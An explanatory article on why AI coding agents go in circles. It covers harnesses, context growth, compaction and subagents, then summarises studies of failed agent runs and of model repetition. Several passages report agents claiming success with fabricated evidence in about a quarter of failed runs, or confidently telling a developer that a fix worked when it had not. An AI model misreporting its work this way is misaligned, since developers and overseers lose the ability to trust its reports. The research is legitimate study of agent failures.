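# Why coding agents go in circles, and how specifications, task files and fresh contexts restrain them

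## How a coding agent works and what it can see

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor from Anysphere are widely used examples. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back a minute or many hours later. Developers use agents to make small repairs, build whole features and migrate old code to new systems.

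On a long task, a coding agent may keep trying the same failed repair, stop following an instruction it received at the start, or invent an answer to a question that nobody had settled. Developers have responded by reviewing a written specification before any code exists, keeping a task list in a file, starting the agent fresh for each task, and checking the result automatically. Whether these measures help, and why they might, depends on what information the model receives each time it chooses an action.

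### One bug fix, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A separate piece of software, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and controls what text the model receives and when it runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in this sense, while some research papers use "scaffold".

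Suppose a shop's monthly sales export leaves out the last day of every month, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The harness puts a lot of other text before that request. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that, in Codex, the model first receives a system message, a list of the available tools and general instructions. It then receives a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask), any standing instructions from the user or the project, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. Together, these make up the context, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next step.

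The model can now either write a final message to the developer or request a tool call. It requests a run of the test suite. The harness runs the tests and appends the output to the context. One test failed because it got 30 days of sales instead of 31. The harness then sends the whole context back to the model, which chooses again.

The model asks to search for the function that selects sales by date, then to read the file containing it. The function includes sales before the end date but not those on it. The model requests an edit to include the end date and runs the tests again. The monthly test passes, but another fails because the weekly report now covers eight days. The agent opens the weekly report's code and finds that an earlier programmer had worked around the bug by adding a day. It removes the extra day and runs the tests a third time. They all pass, and it writes a short message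 describing the change. Since that message contains no tool call, the harness stops and returns control to the developer.

Each pass through this cycle is called a step and usually consists of some reasoning, one action and its result. The repair above took eight steps and a closing message, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The full record of the steps in one run is called a trajectory. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine, and researchers read records of this kind to learn how agents go wrong.

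The model chose the eight steps one at a time, without a prior plan, based on what was in its context at each point. A wrong or missing line in the context can therefore lead to a wrong next step.

### What carries over from one step to the next

The model keeps no memory between calls. It can use text from step three at step eight only because the harness sends that text again. According to Bolin, each Codex request is "stateless", meaning that the harness sends the entire history every time and OpenAI's server does not need to keep the conversation. This design is simple and suits customers who do not want their data stored.

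Because each request repeats the conversation so far, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth request is 200,000 tokens long, but the hundred requests together come to about ten million. Providers reduce the computation with caching, which lets the server reuse its earlier work, but only if the new request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one. The cost of running the model then grows roughly in line with the length of the conversation.

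Harness designers therefore prefer to add new text rather than correct old text. When a developer switches to another folder halfway through a conversation, Codex leaves the old note about the folder in place and appends a new one. File contents also pile up. In the bug fix, the faulty version of the date function stays in the context after the agent has repaired it on disk, and the model has to work out from later entries that the earlier copy is out of date. If the developer edits a file by hand while the agent is working, the model may go on reasoning from a copy that no longer matches the file. AI Weekender's newsletter article *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood* lists such stale reads among ten common failures. Claude Code tries to prevent stale reads by inserting a note when a file that the model has read changes on disk.

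Information lasts longer if it is saved in files. A session is a stretch of work in one continuing context, and in Claude Code a new session starts without the conversation from any earlier one. The project and its version history are still there, and so is CLAUDE.md, a file where developers put instructions that every session should load (other agents read a similar file, AGENTS.md). Claude Code also keeps its own notes on things like the user's preferences, and when a session begins it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first. A decision recorded only in an earlier conversation is missing from a new session. If the developer reopens the old session instead, the harness restores its history and adds to it.

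### When the context fills up

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read and write, combined, in one call. Some windows now hold a million tokens, and long jobs fill even those.

Very little of this comes from the developer. Most of it is tool output, such as files, search results, error messages and logs. Tool output makes up about 70–80% of the context in a typical session with OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, according to a technical paper cited by AI Weekender. That figure is for one agent, but all coding agents add tool output to the context. A single test run with verbose errors can return tens of thousands of tokens, and the harness sends them again with every later request unless it trims them. By then the sentence about the monthly export is a tiny part of what the model reads, and far from the end.

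Harnesses can make room in the context by cutting long outputs short, hiding old ones, or moving a large result to a file and leaving only a pointer to it. When that is not enough, they use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary so that the same session can continue. In early versions of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, and the model then wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Codex now compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and what it carries forward includes an encrypted item that people cannot read.

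Anthropic's guide warns that when Claude Code compacts a conversation into a summary, it preserves the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The guide therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md. Developers can also tell the harness what to focus on in the summary. Compaction can fail when a single file or output is so large that the context fills again straight after each summary. Claude Code stops after a few such attempts and shows an error, to avoid summarising forever.

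The alternative is a context reset, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new one with only chosen files and instructions in its context. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's survey, describes resets in which the harness rebuilds the session from a structured handoff file. The agent then has to rediscover from the code anything the file omits.

A harness can also keep material out of the main context in the first place by starting a subagent, a separate agent with its own context and one job to do. Had the shop's code been large, the main agent might have sent a subagent to find everything that uses the date function. The subagent could read fifty files, and only its summary would come back. A subagent in Claude Code normally begins with none of the main conversation, so it knows only as much about the developer's wishes as the main agent passes on. (The exception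 is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the conversation so far.)

### Iteration, loops and two other failures

Toolmakers call the working cycle "the agent loop", but developers who complain that an agent is looping mean something else. Agents get work done by repeating the cycle many times. In the bug fix, the first edit broke a test, but the failed test showed eight days where there should have been seven, and the agent used that result to make a different edit next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, similarly describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in the light of earlier attempts.

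A loop here means repetition that brings the task no closer to completion. An agent can repeat a command without looping. The agent above ran the same test suite three times, each time on different code, and learned something from every run. It would have been looping if it had run the suite three times without changing anything, or made the same edit again after seeing it fail. An agent is not looping if something new has entered the context since its last attempt and its next attempt makes use of it.

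AI Weekender gives a first-hand account of an agent going in circles. After a small change to a web page broke something elsewhere, the writer asked the agent to fix it. The agent reported that it had made changes, but the page was still broken, and this happened several times until the writer threw the work away and started over. This is one person's story, but it shows that an agent can repeat failed repairs while sending confident messages. The model's statement that it has fixed something is just more text, and only a test or a look at the page can show whether it is true.

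An agent can also lose track of the request. Suppose the developer had added that the weekly report must stay as it is. Eight steps later the model would probably still follow that instruction. After two hundred steps and two compactions, the instruction may be hard to pick out among the logs or missing from the summary, and editing the weekly report will look sensible given the agent's recent steps. This gradual departure of the agent's work from what the developer asked for is usually called drift.

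Agents also improvise when their instructions leave something out, as happened in the bug fix. The developer never said whether a date range includes its last day. The agent decided that it does, and the tests passed. The guess was reasonable, but another program without tests might depend on the old rule. Unlike a loop, this failure produces no wasted steps, so the run looks like a success and the developer may never learn that the agent guessed.

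### What agents can finish in late 2026

Much of the research on these failures relies on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, and human reviewers checked each report for clarity. An agent solves a problem by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench gives agents command-line tasks, such as building software or configuring a server, and checks the results with automatic tests.

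Failure rates on such benchmarks go out of date quickly. The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every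 attempt and was inconsistent on the rest.

By May 2026 the strongest models had outgrown the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Faisal's summary, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week figure, and most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. Even so, the reported doubling time is about half the seven months or so that Osmani was still citing in April 2026. At that slower rate, models would have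 reached day-long tasks in 2028.

Ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and well specified, and most of the older ones can be marked by a program. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real ones and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the real lengths at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

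Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. METR points out that real jobs draw on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of the codebase, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In November it added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research. No model produced a usable design, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came close.

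A failure rate from 2024 or 2025 therefore describes agents far weaker than today's and needs adjusting before it is applied to current ones. The week-long figure can overstate what today's agents can do, because it applies to tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success, and a developer who types one sentence about a broken export has supplied neither.

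## What recorded runs show about going in circles

Some looping agents repeat the same command, which is easy to spot. Others change the wording, the tool or the file each time but get no closer to finishing. Researchers have read thousands of trajectories step by step to learn what starts these loops and how much work they waste. They also want to know whether loops cause runs to fail or only appear once an agent is already in trouble.

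### Kinds of loop

*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in the way agents work, calls the simplest case a duplicate step. The agent makes nearly the same tool call again although nothing important has changed. For example, it reopens the same lines of a file or repeats a search with one word changed. This often happens because the agent lacks the evidence to tell whether its last call settled the question. The benchmark separately defines a "tool call chain", in which the agent alternates between two actions (A, B, A, B).

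A program can catch duplicate steps by comparing commands as text, but it would miss what *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) calls a functional cycle. In a functional cycle, the agent repeats a sequence in different words or with different tools and returns to where it was without learning anything. It might look for a function with one search tool, then with another, then by listing the folder, and each time end up at the same file with the same question. To recognise these cycles, the researchers had a language model read the surrounding steps and judge whether the sequences did the same thing.

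An agent that has misdiagnosed a bug can also try one new repair after another. Each looks sensible by itself, but none can work because the fault lies somewhere else. These attempts waste more steps than plain repetition does.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how runs go wrong. They collected Terminal-Bench runs by seven 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder and Devstral 2. Each model worked in three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2). After dropping tasks that some model-harness combinations had not completed, they had 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run. Two people then read every failed run in full and agreed on the labels.

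For each failed run, the annotators marked three moments. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, which need not be the first mistake in the run. It came at a median of step 7, about a quarter of the way through the median failed run of 27 steps. Lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on a correct path, came at a median of about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a failed check, came at a median of about step 16.

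When the gap is measured within each run, the agent had a median of only one step to correct itself after the decisive error, not the five steps that subtracting 7 from 12 would suggest. About 39% of the decisive errors left no time for correction, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

One run by GPT-5 shows how an error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The `cd` failed to take it there but printed nothing, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that it was in the repository. By step 6 it had settled on building the site in the wrong folder, and it wrote pages there for the next sixteen steps without an error. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished site, and the version-control program reported that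 the folder was not a repository.

The agent could have found the mistake at step 3 by printing the name of the current folder. The run didn't look like a loop, because every step produced new work. Many failed runs are like this, and a search for repeated commands would miss them.

### False premises

Zhao and colleagues also asked what caused each decisive error. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed. Another 32.8% of failures came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% came mostly from obstacles in the environment, such as a blocked resource. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine. In a further 14.9%, the agent neglected a stated requirement.

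A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how an agent can adopt a false premise. The task was to create a shared folder at a particular location and set its access rules. The agent began its first command with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed because the machine could not find `sudo`, but the agent inferred that it lacked permission.

Its next command created the folder without `sudo` and then called `sudo` to add a user group. The shell would run the second half only if the first half worked, so the new error about `sudo` meant that the folder now existed. But the agent moved the whole job to a temporary folder and then to its home folder. It set up the access rules correctly there and checked them carefully, but the folder was in the wrong place.

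Once an agent has adopted a false premise, its later steps can be consistent with one another and still make no progress. Agents sometimes adopt a false premise to fill a gap in the developer's instructions, but in both of these runs the agent was wrong about the machine and could have checked.

Misuse of available information was the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and harness, ranging from 44% of failures for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. But the line between misused information and missing knowledge is not sharp. An annotator who knows how the run ended can easily find the clue that the agent missed. Gemini's error could equally be classified as lack of knowledge, on the grounds that Gemini did not know what a missing `sudo` implies. The two annotators agreed well on the causes (a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both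 knew how the runs had ended.

### What agents do once a run is lost

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the rest, the agent carried on, and Zhao and colleagues sorted these runs by what took up most of the remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
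| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

When developers say an agent is going in circles, they usually mean that it is repairing the wrong problem or repeating the same approach. Together, these two behaviors took up 68% of the wasted steps, although they dominated only 39% of the failed runs. Repairing the wrong problem wasted more steps than repetition did. In runs where this happened, the agent detected that something was wrong and kept working on it, but never reconsidered its diagnosis.

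Fabrication was more common than the table suggests, because agents also fabricated evidence in runs they spent mostly on something else. Counting those cases, 26% of failed runs contained a false claim of success. Fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of the runs where it occurred, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the original cause.

Steps are "wasted" here only in the sense that the run later failed, and some may have been reasonable attempts. Stopping sooner is not always better. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats giving up before trying a recovery as a separate failure from carrying on after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help.

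Successful runs also contained many errors, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Agents saw error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but they responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

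That contrast probably overstates the difference in behaviour. In many failed runs, lock-in came within a step or so of the decisive error, and the first visible sign often came after that, too late for the agent to respond in time. Even so, the figures suggest that recovery depends on getting a signal early and changing course in response.

An outside observer would have struggled to intervene in time. Zhao and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify whether each of 600 runs had already passed lock-in, based on the run's opening part and without information about how it ended. The model detected 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements.

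Giving the monitor the requirements helped most in runs where the agent had neglected one of them. It caught 3% of those runs without the requirements and 22% with them. For runs with false premises, the figure rose from 15% to 32%. A monitor can't tell that an agent is building the wrong thing unless it knows what the software is supposed to do. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, depending on the version. Automatic loop detection looks for repetition instead of judging the work, and it misses some failures too.

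### Whether loops cause failure

If loops made runs fail, they should be much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) counted loops with fixed rules, so no person or model had to judge what the agent was thinking. They recorded 2,500 runs, covering all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with five combinations of harness and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6, Codex ran GPT-5.4, and the open-source agent OpenCode ran both models as well as GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model.

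Their clearest warning sign was the search loop, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit and no test in between. It appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of resolved ones. Three other patterns were also more common in failed runs:

- The agent read the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it (44.7% of failed runs, 34.0% of resolved runs).
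- It repeated an identical search within ten actions (11.4% and 9.6%).
- It went at least twice through a cycle of reading a file, making an edit that failed or that it later undid, and reading the file again (8.8% and 5.0%).

These gaps are modest. Based on the counts, agents solved the task in about two thirds of the runs with a search loop and 78% of the runs without one. The rule also flags useful work, such as an agent reading ten different files to understand an unfamiliar project.

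Task difficulty accounts for part of the remaining gap. Hard tasks call for more searching, and agents fail them more often whatever they do. Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on tasks that human reviewers thought would take under 15 minutes. The share rose to 49.5% for tasks of up to an hour and 67.6% for longer ones. Failure rates for the same three groups were 15%, 31% and 60%.

If search loops were connected with failure only through these three grades of difficulty, they would still appear in about 50% of failed runs and 43% of resolved ones. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for roughly six points of the 15-point gap. Differences in difficulty within each grade could explain some of the other nine.

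Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Search loops were still more common in failed runs. But repeated searches and the cycles of failed edits were now more common in resolved runs, so neither reliably indicates failure.

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that failed runs by three agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and they recommended ways to make agents abandon unproductive paths. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents they examined, across 9,374 runs. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the agents that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6).

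The comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may simply be more thorough, so it doesn't show that longer runs are better. It does show that a high step count is poor evidence of a loop. On one task, an agent using Kimi K2 and another using GPT-4 each took 32 steps. The Kimi K2 agent explored the code first, went through several failed patches and then got a test to pass. The GPT-4 agent started editing at once and alternated between patches and errors until the end. Across all 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, which is another reason not to treat a long stretch of reading as a fault.

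One way to test whether repetition causes failure is to prevent it. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes an attempt to stop a 32-billion-parameter open model from repeating itself, which it often did on tasks it failed. The harness warned the model after four or six repeats of a command. If the model persisted, the harness made it choose again, up to ten times, until it produced a different command. This reduced the repetition, but *SWE-smith* suggests that repeated actions may be a symptom of a task that is difficult for the model rather than a failure in their own right.

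Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, reached a similar view from 2,518 runs. They separated mistakes that started a problem from mistakes that followed from an earlier one. Of the faulty actions, which include repeating a failed command, 35% had started a problem, compared with 69% of reasoning faults.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering runs, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. An agent that is repeating itself has therefore often made the important mistake some steps earlier, and forcing it to choose a different command does not correct that mistake.

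The harness also affects these patterns. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 kept rereading files in 43.6% of its OpenCode runs but only 16.9% of its Claude Code runs, with similar success rates. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three smaller open-weight models in six harnesses and found that a model's most common kind of failure could change with the harness. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, reports that agents with nearly the same results can work in consistently different ways. Loop counts from one product may therefore be a poor guide to another.

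### What labels made in hindsight can miss

Much of this evidence depends on someone reading a finished run and identifying the step where it went wrong. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues, using a different definition of a mistake, found that in about 43% of failed runs, problems built up gradually with no single turning point. Some of the errors that Zhao and colleagues marked as decisive may therefore be one weak decision among several.

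The two studies do agree on timing. Rahman and colleagues found that the median first mistake on Terminal-Bench came at step 7, and the other study found the median decisive error at the same step. But both used the same public collection of runs, so this is not independent confirmation. On SWE-bench tasks, the median first mistake came at step 14.

Another weakness of lock-in is that it only marks the point after which nobody saw the agent recover. Zhao and colleagues say this does not prove recovery was impossible. Models choose their steps partly at random, so the same agent might have succeeded from the same position on another try.

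Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting agents in the middle of failed runs. They restored the files and context from a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. Repeating this at different steps showed where the chance of success fell. They ran an average of 331 continuations per failed run. The main experiment covered 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

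They then asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The models picked the step with the largest fall in only seven of 188 answers. GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

A human annotator did somewhat better, but the agent's chance of success again did not fall at five of the ten human labels the researchers tested. Ten labels from one person cannot overturn the findings on Terminal-Bench, where two people checked each failed run. But they are a reason to read a label such as "step 7" as where careful readers see the decisive error, which may not be where the agent lost its chance of success.

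The models in these studies are also weaker than the best ones now in use. The 21 combinations on Terminal-Bench passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version, Rahman and colleagues report a first-attempt success rate of 81.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The restart study used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to judge another model's work. Newer agents probably fail less often because of a missing `sudo`, but it is not known whether they still spend most of their wasted steps repairing the wrong problem.

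Whether restarting a run helps depends on the step at which it restarts. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the step they identified from their measurements would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had marked would lower it by three to eight percentage points.

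## Why a model repeats its own earlier steps

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running it picks one and adds it to the context for the next prediction. An agent's reasoning, commands and mistakes therefore all affect its later steps, and researchers have proposed several ways this could cause loops. They have tested a few of these in coding agents, but most of the tightly controlled evidence comes from mathematics problems and artificial tasks.

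### Copying as a habit of language models

Text in the context usually makes similar text more likely to follow. Most of the time this is useful, because writers repeat themselves, and programmers do so even more. If a program calls a variable `order_total` on line 10, it will probably use the same name on line 50, so a model that learns to predict code learns to copy. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) points to induction heads as a mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These components of the model find an earlier occurrence of the current text and favour whatever followed it.

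*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces wide interest in repetition by language models to a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues. That paper showed that models produced bland, repetitive text when the software kept choosing the most likely continuation. Welleck and colleagues responded in the same year with a training method that lowers the probability of repeated text. In 2022 Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely the model is to write it again.

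Ordinary chat models looped less as they got larger and their training data improved. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write out many steps of reasoning before they answer.

### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues gave open-weight reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a short passage) at least 20 times.

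At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a related model with 32 billion parameters looped in 37%. Hard problems produced more loops than easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the written reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in about 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in learning, because a model that had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly would not loop so much more often. They used a small maze-like task to show two ways such errors can cause loops.

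In the first, the model stands at a junction with five paths and can also go back to the start. The training examples take the correct path 70% of the time and go back 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which path is correct, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%. Going back is then the most likely single move, so a model that always takes the most likely move keeps returning to the start. In general, if the examples go back with probability r and the model can't distinguish between n ways forward, each way forward gets (1 − r)/n. Such a model loops whenever r is larger than that.

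A coding agent may be in a similar position when it can't tell which of several repairs is right but can always read the file again. That is an inference, since the experiment involved no coding agents.

The second kind of loop can occur without a hard choice. In this case the examples took all five paths equally often, and the model learned nearly equal probabilities, with a slight lean towards one or two paths. This lean persisted, and on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction the model's first choice was the same as before. At temperature zero, it took its most-visited path about 12 times per run and reached the goal in 44% of runs, compared with about 99% when the software added some randomness. An agent that restarts a diagnosis and reaches the same wrong answer would look much like this.

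Once a loop has begun, the model also grows more confident in continuing it. Adding randomness to the model's choices breaks many loops but doesn't correct the faulty probabilities. In a harder version of the junction task, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 moves on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that models start circling before they repeat themselves word for word. At first the sentences differ but return to the same few ideas, often after a run of sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". This resembles the functional cycles in coding runs, where an agent changes its search tool and ends up at the same file. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck because it attends mostly to recent text, which by then is repetitive.

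The benchmark consists of 700 long calculations and puzzles of kinds that tend to cause loops. One 7-billion-parameter model looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on, and nearly all of those loops were strings of digits. Word-for-word loops are therefore probably a minor problem for the strongest models.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan's data, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of one model family, and stays around 30% across the sizes of another. How developers trained a model may matter more than its size.

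### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can also keep making errors without repeating any text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors make new ones more likely. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

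All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This could be because the context was getting longer, or because it was filling with the model's own wrong answers.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of those were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the invented answers contained no errors. As the share of errors rose, accuracy dropped for both these models and smaller ones.

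Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for getting the task right, or because the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn independently. The experiment does not show which reason matters.

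Most current coding agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning may affect them less than it affected the models that answered directly. But the result for reasoning models comes from one model family doing simple addition. A coding agent also has to build on its earlier steps, because the files it has changed stay changed.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in annotated agent failures on three benchmarks outside coding. They judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They based this on descriptions of finished runs, which cannot show that the earlier errors caused the later ones.

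### When a failed attempt stays in the context

Harnesses normally keep a failed command in the context along with its error message, so that the model can learn from it. Gumaan measured whether it does. He compared the probability of a failing action before the attempt with its probability once the context contained the action and the error:

gain = log P(action | context before) − log P(action | context with the failure)

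A positive gain means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the action. The average gain was negative for all six models he tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate tool calls, the probability share of the one that had just failed rose from 6% to 54%. He also tested three of the models on repairing Python functions, with real error output, and they showed the same effect.

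Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. Most of the effect remained, and he attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call's text. More detailed error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the result. The model became slightly more likely to repeat a call when the error message quoted it, as Python error messages often do.

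Copying was only part of the problem. In a trial on 24 tasks with one small model at temperature zero, 31% of failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed calls from the context raised that share to 80%, because the model then received the same context as before and produced the same action. Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut the share to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks. The attempt in *SWE-smith* to suppress repeated commands had suggested the same.

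These results don't show how a large model behaves. The effect was weaker in the larger models within each family, but Gumaan warns against extending the trend beyond the sizes he tested. The nearest observation from a full coding agent is anecdotal. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that when the agent's harness inserted the same reminder at every step, the agent began to loop on the reminder.

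Studies of repeated repair attempts often find that later tries succeed less often. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes effectiveness falling roughly exponentially. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model solved 60% of the remaining coding exercises on its second try and 20% on its fourth. The easier exercises had already been solved by the fourth try, so the rate would have fallen even if the earlier failures had done no harm. When the same model then switched to reasoning mode, it solved 13 of the 28 exercises still left, so it had been capable of solving many of them.

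Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, tried to calculate how much failed attempts left in the context hurt later ones. One agent had solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.761)³, or 98.6%, within three. Yang attributed the shortfall to the earlier failures and estimated that they made an error seven times as likely at each step.

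That estimate is weak because it comes from fitting one adjustable number to one published score, which guaranteed a close fit. Yang's paper also reports an agent that started fresh on every retry and fell even further short. It solved 49.5% of tasks in five attempts, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. He attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain the first gap.

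*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on real Python bugs. The study retried each of 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini from the original code, with and without a transcript of the failure. Retries with the transcript succeeded 39.2% of the time, and those without it 29.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval ran from a decrease of half a percentage point to an increase of 19 points, so the transcript is unlikely to have lowered the success rate much. The larger GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference with a wider margin of error.

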